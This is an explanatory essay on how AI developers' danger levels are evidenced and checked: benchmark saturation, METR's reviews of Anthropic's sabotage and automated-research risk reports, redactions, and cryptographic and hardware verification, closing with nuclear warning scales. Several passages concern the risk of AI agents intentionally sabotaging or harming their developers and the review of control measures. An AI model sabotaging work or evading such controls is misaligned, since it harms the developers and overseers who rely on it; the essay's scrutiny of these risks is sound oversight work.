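Stein-Perlman complained mainly that companies' 2025 reports often presented strong results and concluded that the model was safe, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI found that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and that the fourth was becoming too easy, but it still placed the model below High. It described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but didn't explain why it thought they couldn't already do so.

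The hacking tests had similar problems. OpenAI concluded that its models couldn't succeed often enough at professional-level challenges to be dangerous, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the threshold for danger was 75% or 99%. Anthropic didn't give Claude Opus 4's score on three simulated networks, but reported that it did better than an earlier model, which had already broken into two of them.

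A level can be right even if the published evidence doesn't support it. Stein-Perlman thinks the Meta model in the badly elicited hacking tests did lack dangerous abilities. If so, Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests couldn't establish that, and the same method would presumably have cleared a dangerous model too.

One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds on the grounds that the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as keeping track of a long project. A model can therefore do very well on them and still be of little use to an attacker. This is a reasonable defense of the levels but a weaker one of the reports, because the companies could have made the argument themselves. If the argument is right, a high score is also weak evidence of danger, and the companies needed other evidence.

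Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much affect companies' decisions. That doubt now looks too pessimistic, because OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 after worrying results.

Later reports have addressed part of the complaint. In Astra's system card, OpenAI compares many of the scores with thresholds. Readers can now see those thresholds, though they may still disagree about where they should be.

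The complaint still applies to claims about overall risk. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) finds that when a company makes a summary claim, such as that its model poses low risk to critical infrastructure, the methods are typically vague, the testers work for the company and outsiders have no independent access.

Some of the evidence for such claims is also private. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

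In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model released the same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release it under ASL-3 safeguards. But he thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

### When a model outgrows the test

A test stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. METR's *time horizon*, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, ran into this problem in 2026. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then gives each model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

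p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do. The model itself usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

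*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had few tasks that long and had only estimated how long many of them would take people. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR was running out of them.

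METR could estimate only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is about 19 months of progress at one doubling every seven months. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, but a model could still be much more capable than it appears.

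METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The full title of METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Developers can train models more easily on work that a computer can check, so a test made up of such work may overstate how good models are at other work.

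The speed of progress seems easier to measure than the ability of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis handles the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A threshold that depends on how fast AI is improving, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly does, might therefore be easier to check than one set at a particular horizon.

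Increasing the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

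*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks also no longer distinguish between models, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An average score can hide such gains. Suppose a test has 80 easy tasks that every new model completes and 20 hard ones. If one model completes 2 of the hard tasks and its successor completes 10, the overall score rises only from 82% to 90%, even though the newer model completes five times as many hard tasks.

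### Is a generally smarter model more dangerous?

One way to keep measuring models as tests wear out is to combine many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). The calculation estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the expected scores

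1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fit the actual ones as well as possible. Not every model has taken every test. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one show how much harder the second is, which lets Epoch compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 130 should score about 27%, and one with an ECI of 150 about 73%. Between ECIs of 180 and 190, the expected score rises only from 98% to 99%. The index can outlast any single benchmark, but Epoch needs new, harder ones to tell models in that range apart.

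Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark results to be scored. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon METR measures for models. A model's score can shift slightly as new results come in, even if nobody has retested that model. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates their scores on the index.

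Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch's capabilities index with Mythos Preview. This version combines internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it. Epoch's code is public, but outsiders can't fully reproduce Anthropic's figures without the company's internal benchmark results.

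An index like this is a rough guide to danger because a model's abilities don't all rise together. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that models had fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A high average doesn't guarantee that a model has the particular skills an attacker needs.

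A specialized model can be more dangerous than its general score suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 that was trained further for biology research and is offered only to vetted organizations. Outside biology, it is about as capable as GPT-5.5. A general index would presumably give the two models similar scores, even though they differ in biology, a field where OpenAI worries about weapons.

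Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, but even a cybersecurity score can leave the danger unclear. Epoch's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses skeptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch's review of the public evidence found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A single hacking score would have hidden that difference, which matters to defenders because a model that is good at exploiting flaws makes patching known ones more urgent.

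A general index is probably most useful for deciding which models to test first. A sudden jump in score is a good reason to look for dangerous abilities. A low score is some reassurance about an ordinary model, but much less about one trained specifically for biology or hacking.

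## How can outsiders check a level when the evidence is secret?

Someone who can't see the evidence for a danger level can rely on a reviewer who has seen it, or on a mathematical proof about the evidence that doesn't reveal it. AI companies have mostly used reviewers so far, and the best-documented reviews are METR's.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers the risk that AI agents will intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, such as how they used those models themselves. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the agreements, adds that METR reviewed nonpublic information about alignment and the companies' control measures.

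According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control.

A company could therefore keep a fact out of the public report, but it couldn't change a conclusion. However, it might withhold the evidence needed to make a worrying conclusion convincing.

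Covering four companies at once probably made it easier to be frank. METR's main conclusions describe agents at "AI companies" in general, so a company could approve them without admitting anything about itself. But customers and investors can't tell from these conclusions whether one company is much worse than the other three.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first review, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained additional private evidence, and found the redactions "justified on balance". METR didn't expect its methods to work if a developer tried to game the review.

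In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report on Claude Opus 4.6, a passage headed "Redaction decisions" judges the five cuts by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic cut, and what kind of material;
- whether METR agreed with the published reasons;
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any cut was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

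METR mostly approved of the redactions. It found that one of the four passages labeled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have labeled the "public safety" redaction "public safety and operational security". It thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

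That last finding is probably the most useful for outsiders. Readers can assess most of the argument themselves if a reviewer's conclusion doesn't depend on hidden text, and otherwise they know they are relying on the reviewer.

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses redactions much more briefly, because Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific cuts. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have left out the nonpublic evidence behind that section. So a review of redactions can miss the most important omissions.

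The review was more valuable for what METR found in the evidence. Anthropic based its main argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

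The other answers were also weak evidence. The lowest option employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" risk rating if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A one-line statement that METR agreed with the rating would have been true but would have hidden METR's view that the company's evidence was inadequate.

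In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them using METR's findings. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more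 informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't see how close the estimate was to the threshold or how unsure Anthropic was.

### When the reviewer can't show its evidence

METR's most ambitious review so far is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held roughly 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

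METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. Scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

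The public can't examine much of the reasoning behind these numbers. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

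Anthropic's reason has some force if a faster race between developers is dangerous. But it could justify hiding almost any good evidence on this subject, because a detailed explanation of how a company sped up its research would nearly always help a competitor.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) declined on the company's behalf on December 4, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that can keep it confidential.

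Byrne's argument seems right but incomplete. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so the main danger is a leak. But the committee would probably need expert help to judge the evidence, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both can draw on government knowledge of weapons and attacks that private reviewers lack. They generally tell developers more than they tell the public.

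In May 2024, the UK institute published test results for five leading models but identified them only by colors, such as Red and Purple. The public learned roughly what the models could do, but not which company had built each one. Later that year, the British and American institutes published joint reports on named models, including OpenAI's o1.

The institutes report weaknesses in safeguards to the developer first, as is usual for software flaws. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that CAISI had privately told it about two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day.

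CAISI has been more open about models from companies that aren't its partners. Its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek names the models and compares their scores with those of American ones. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the developer's permission to test them. But the US government has an interest in making Chinese models look worse, so outsiders have reason to want the methods published as well as the scores.

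Another weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. On December 3, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute had good relations with Anthropic and other developers, and was still testing the most capable models before their release. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), doesn't list the models or mention any refusals. A list of the models the institute had and hadn't tested would reveal nothing hazardous, and would show people when a government check was missing.

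### Payment, access and vetoes

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It doesn't seem to need the companies' money, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

METR does need access to companies' models, which is harder to replace than money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR can't study a company's secret models without the company's cooperation. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

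The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal, even over eight months:

| METR's work, with date of publication | What METR worked from | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report (March 2026) | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact sensitive information or veto publication |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research (May 2026) | A private supplement and correspondence | Redact or veto, though it made no redactions |
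| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Internal models and private information from four companies | Approve which nonpublic evidence appeared, without editorial control |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests by METR | Review and edit the text before METR signed off |
| Assessment of research acceleration (November 2026) | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Redact nonpublic information, though METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

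A veto does more damage than a redaction, even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether an unfavorable review would have appeared. METR said in March that it wanted to limit companies to redactions, and its November terms are close to that. The summary on Mythos 5.1 gave the company more control, since METR (2026) drafted it and Anthropic could then edit it for the system card. METR did disclose this in a note above the text.

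Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

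Later events partly support this criticism. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer, and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. During the same assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on this, and it couldn't insist on the check, as a bank supervisor presumably could have.

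But Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and revealed how much the company had redacted. METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, so it isn't a check the way a regulator is, but it has given the public bad news that Anthropic hadn't published.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult questions. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators, because other experts could see that the work was poor.

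The November assessment fell short of this standard, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. More reviewers might help. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and access to internal tools but kept its right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team with the same access could repeat the work and get the same answer, readers would depend less on METR's judgment.

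### Grading the audit

Readers who see that outsiders have reviewed a danger level may not know how long the review took, or whether the reviewers examined the company's systems or only its slides. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed grades that would make this clear. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

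AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access, examine more of the company and rely less on its word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and it might be good enough for an international treaty. AVERI recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

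These levels grade the audit, not the model, so an AAL-1 audit might correctly find that a model is safe, and an AAL-4 audit might find that it's extremely dangerous. A model's risk level would be most informative alongside the audit's level, since "very low risk" is a much weaker claim at AAL-1 than at AAL-3.

AVERI's scale also helps compare METR's reviews. METR drew mainly on information from Anthropic for its summary on Mythos 5.1 and did its own testing within ten business days, so that review probably belongs near the bottom of the scale. The eleven-week assessment of research acceleration went considerably further. Neither comes close to AAL-4, because METR depended on the company for its access and much of its data.

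### Hash commitments

Cryptographic tools could reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. The simplest is the hash commitment, which Anthropic used for unpatched software flaws.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Even a tiny change produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code or to work backward from a code to an unknown document.

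A developer with a secret evaluation report can therefore publish the report's code today. When it releases the report a year later, anyone can run the same function on it and compare the result with the published code. If the two match, the developer had that exact report when it published the code.

But a hash doesn't hide a document that someone can guess. Suppose the document contains only the words "Danger level: High", and everyone knows the scale has five levels. An outsider can hash all five possible versions and see which one matches. If the document rated four areas on that scale, there would be 625 possible versions, which a computer could hash in a fraction of a second. The same problem affects a long report if outsiders know everything in it except one score.

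The solution is to add a long random string to the document before hashing it and keep the string secret until the document comes out. With a 128-bit string, a guesser would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each sentence.

A developer can also commit to a report in pieces. It splits the report into, say, eight passages, adds a separate random string to each, and hashes each passage with its string. It joins the eight resulting codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four codes, and repeats this until one code remains, which it publishes. To reveal a single passage later, it releases the passage, its random string and three of the intermediate codes. Readers can use these to recompute the published code without seeing the other seven passages. For a report with 1,024 passages, they would need only ten intermediate codes.

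This would suit redacted risk reports. A developer could publish a report with gaps and reveal the missing parts one at a time as the reasons for secrecy expired. Byrne's committee could also use such a code to check that a confidential copy of METR's assessment matched the one METR finished in November.

A hash commitment doesn't prove that anything in the document is true. Until somebody reveals the document, readers can't tell whether it describes a serious flaw or something irrelevant. A dishonest developer could also commit to two reports with opposite conclusions about a model's safety and later reveal whichever looked better. Numbering the commitments and promising to reveal each document by a certain date would make this harder, though the developer could still break the promise.

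### Tests with hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Paul Bricman, 2023) applied the same idea to dangerous-capability evaluations. Test authors normally publish a benchmark with its answers so that anyone can grade a model, but the answers to a test about weapons may be hazardous. Bricman proposed publishing the questions with only hashes of the answers.

A developer would put each question to its model, hash the model's answer and compare the result with the published hash of the correct answer. A match means the model was right. The developer can score the model without an answer key, and the test's authors don't need access to the model.

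A hashed answer key only works if answers match exactly. If the key is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, France", the hashes differ and the model gets no credit. Question writers therefore have to ask for short answers in a fixed format, which are easy to guess. They can't fix this by adding a secret random string to each answer before hashing, because the grader has to be able to compute the hash.

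They can use a deliberately slow hash function instead. If each hash takes one second and there are 10,000 possible answers, trying them all takes almost three hours. That might deter someone with hundreds of questions to answer, but not someone who badly wants a single answer. A good AI model could also narrow the list to 50 likely answers, which would take less than a minute to check.

Hashed answers can help an attacker. Someone with five plausible answers and no laboratory could hash each one and compare it with the published hash to learn which is correct. The questions also stay public, which may create an attention hazard by showing which problems experts consider important. Hashing seems most suitable for questions with long, exact answers, where nobody could easily list the possibilities.

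A match shows that the model gave the author's answer, but not that the author was right. Organizers could catch some mistakes by having several experts answer independently and keeping only the questions on which their hashes agree. The public also has to trust the developer to report its score honestly, because hashing the answers doesn't verify the reported score.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

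A *zero-knowledge proof* could show that a reported score is genuine. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

You can convince a color-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ in color without revealing which one is red. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you would be right only half the time, so your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

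South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used proofs of this general kind for AI test scores. The developer first publishes a hash *c* of its model's secret weights. It then runs the model on a public test *T*, gets a score *s*, and produces a proof of the statement:

*There are weights w such that hash(w) = c, and a model with weights w scores s on T.*

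Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The developer can't invent the score or secretly test a different model from the one it committed to. A customer could later ask for a similar proof that the model answering their questions has the same weights.

The main practical problem is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on models much smaller than the ones that get danger levels. Their system also makes the test inputs public, which is unsuitable for hazardous questions and lets a developer train its model on them. A more elaborate proof could hide the test too, but then readers would have even less idea of what the score meant.

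Even a genuine score can mislead. Developers usually want high scores on benchmarks, and a proof stops them from exaggerating. But on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may prefer a low score, which it can get without faking any calculation by using a poor prompt, allowing only one attempt, or testing a version of the model that refuses to answer. A proven high score is therefore good evidence that the model has the tested ability, but a proven low score is weak evidence that it doesn't.

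### Audits inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can keep both the model and the test secret with much less computation. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can also sign a record of which program is running there.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed using this for tests of AI models when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. An audit would go roughly as follows:

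1. The developer and the auditor agree on a testing program and inspect its code.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a record containing the program's hash, so that both sides can check it's the one they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The program runs the test inside the sealed area and releases only the results.
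5. The processor signs a record that links the results to the hashes of the program, the model and the test.

The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer can't train its next model on the test questions because it never sees them. The public gets a signed score. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1, a far more realistic model than zero-knowledge proofs can easily handle.

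Outsiders still have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections. Some require physical access to the machine, which is a serious concern if the developer runs the audit in its own data center. An auditor could reduce the risk by using hardware at a site that neither side controls.

The processor signs a score regardless of the test's quality, so the signed record also can't show whether the questions measured anything dangerous, whether the answer key was right, or whether a more patient tester could have got better results from the model.

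People have to judge the test, but they can do so without seeing the model. Several experts, including some the developer didn't choose, could read the questions in private and publish a signed statement about what a given score would imply, along with a hash of the test. Secure hardware could then show that the developer's model took exactly that test. The experts should also choose the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, because a developer that controls those can still get a low score from a dangerous model.

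## What have nuclear and terrorism warning scales shown?

Governments published danger levels for nuclear accidents and terrorism long before AI companies had any, so there is a record of how such levels work in practice. The record is patchy, with much more about how officials set the levels than about whether the levels made anyone safer.

### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is the closest equivalent to a worldwide danger level. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to communicate how much an event matters for safety, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). At first it covered only nuclear power plants. By 2006 it also covered other nuclear facilities, radiation sources and transport. More than 60 countries were using it, according to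 IAEA slides from that year.

The IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* sets out the levels. Levels 1 to 3 are *incidents* (anomaly, incident and serious incident), and levels 4 to 7 are *accidents* (accident with local consequences, accident with wider consequences, serious accident and major accident). Level 0 is for events that don't matter for safety.

Officials rate an event by three criteria and use the highest result:

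- the actual consequences, meaning the radiation dose people received or the amount of radioactive material that escaped;
- the damage inside the site, which indicates how badly the public might have been hurt;
- the failure of safety measures, which indicates how close the event came to causing harm.

The last criterion lets officials rate a near miss in which nobody was exposed to anything.

The IAEA designed the scale so that each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, which would make a level 7 accident about a hundred times as severe as a level 5. But only some of the criteria, such as the amount of radioactive material released, can increase tenfold. The failure of a safety system can't be measured in the same way, so Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* cautions against reading each level as a fixed multiple of the one below.

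The country where the event happens assigns the rating. It can publish a provisional rating before it has all the details and explain any difference when it publishes the final one, according to the Spanish industry body Foro Nuclear's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. A high rating may embarrass a government, just as it may embarrass a company, but at least the criteria are the same for everyone.

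### Fukushima's changing rating

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The next day, the country's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident at the first reactor a 4. On March 18 it rated each of the three reactors a 5. On April 12 it rated all three together as a single event at 7, the highest level, which only the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had reached before.

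Most of the radioactive material escaped in March, but anyone who followed only the ratings might have thought that the accident became a hundred times worse between March 18 and April 12. The rating rose because its basis changed. The regulator had first looked at damage to the reactor cores, and damage inside a plant can't by itself justify more than a 5. A higher rating required an estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped, which took weeks.

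Most of the increase came from finally having a figure for the release. Combining the reactors explains only a small part of it. Three equal releases total three times as much as one, which is only about half a level (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48) on a scale where each level is ten times the last.

The low early ratings probably did little direct harm, because officials didn't wait for higher ones before acting. The government told everyone within 20 kilometers of the plant to leave on March 12, when the rating was still 4. This suggests that the rating wasn't much use for deciding what to do.

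Critics also object that the scale's highest level, 7, has no upper limit. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated 7, although Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactive material, a difference that should put them a full level apart. Critics have found the ratings inconsistent, and incomplete because many events were never rated.

INES is a tool for informing the public quickly, so it is reasonable to defend a provisional rating as better than silence. But the word "provisional" doesn't indicate which way the rating is likely to move. While an accident continues, the total release can only grow, so an early rating is more likely to be too low than too high. "At least 5" would have been more accurate than "5" and just as quick to publish. The same applies to an AI developer that has tested a new model for only a few days.

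### Colors for American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates weaknesses at nuclear plants before they cause an accident. It gives each problem that inspectors find a color. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines *green* as very low significance, *white* as low to moderate, *yellow* as substantial and *red* as high. Performance indicators, which are measurements that plants report every quarter, also have colors.

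The color largely determines how the NRC responds. Once a plant has corrected a green finding, the NRC doesn't need to do anything more. For the other colors, the agency uses a published table, called the action matrix, to choose a response, which can be extra inspections or, at worst, an order to shut the plant down. So a plant's managers can roughly predict how the NRC will respond to a yellow finding, and people living nearby know that somebody is dealing with it.

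The NRC also doesn't use colors it can't justify. Its indicator for security equipment never goes above white because, as the agency explains in its *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), it has no risk data linking any particular reading to a mandatory shutdown. The agency acknowledges that it set the remaining thresholds by professional judgment.

### Security findings: "greater than green"

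If inspectors find a safety problem at a plant, the public can see its color and read about it. If they find a *security* problem, such as a weakness in how guards would respond to an attack, the public learns only whether the finding is green or "greater than green", which covers white, yellow and red. The NRC withholds the exact color and the nature of the problem to avoid showing possible attackers where a plant is vulnerable.

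This is still the rule. The NRC describes it in its latest annual report, and the agency's manual, in force since July 1, 2026, does not change it. According to the manual, the Commission (the agency's governing body) also decided to withhold the number of findings above green, but the annual report gives a national total, which was zero for 2025.

The NRC used to publish more. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the agency, recounts the history in comments to it (UCS, 2008). In about 1999, when the NRC was designing the color system, officials considered whether security colors would help saboteurs and decided that the risk was acceptable. They reconsidered after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and reached the same conclusion. One published finding, a yellow one from 2002 about the Vermont Yankee plant, mentioned weaknesses in the plant's response strategy without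 specifying them and stated that an NRC specialist had confirmed that temporary protections were in place.

In August 2004, the staff took all of this off the agency's website because the Commission had told them to "make no information publicly available". The agency's general test for secrecy had previously covered information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". In 2004, the Commission extended it to information that could reasonably be expected to be useful to an adversary (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*). The new test lets the agency withhold far more, since almost any fact about a plant's security could be useful to somebody.

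The Commission then relaxed the rule a little in 2006, when it decided to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports (Smith, 2006, *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*). The letters show whether inspectors found problems and confirm that the plant has fixed or compensated for them, but don't describe them.

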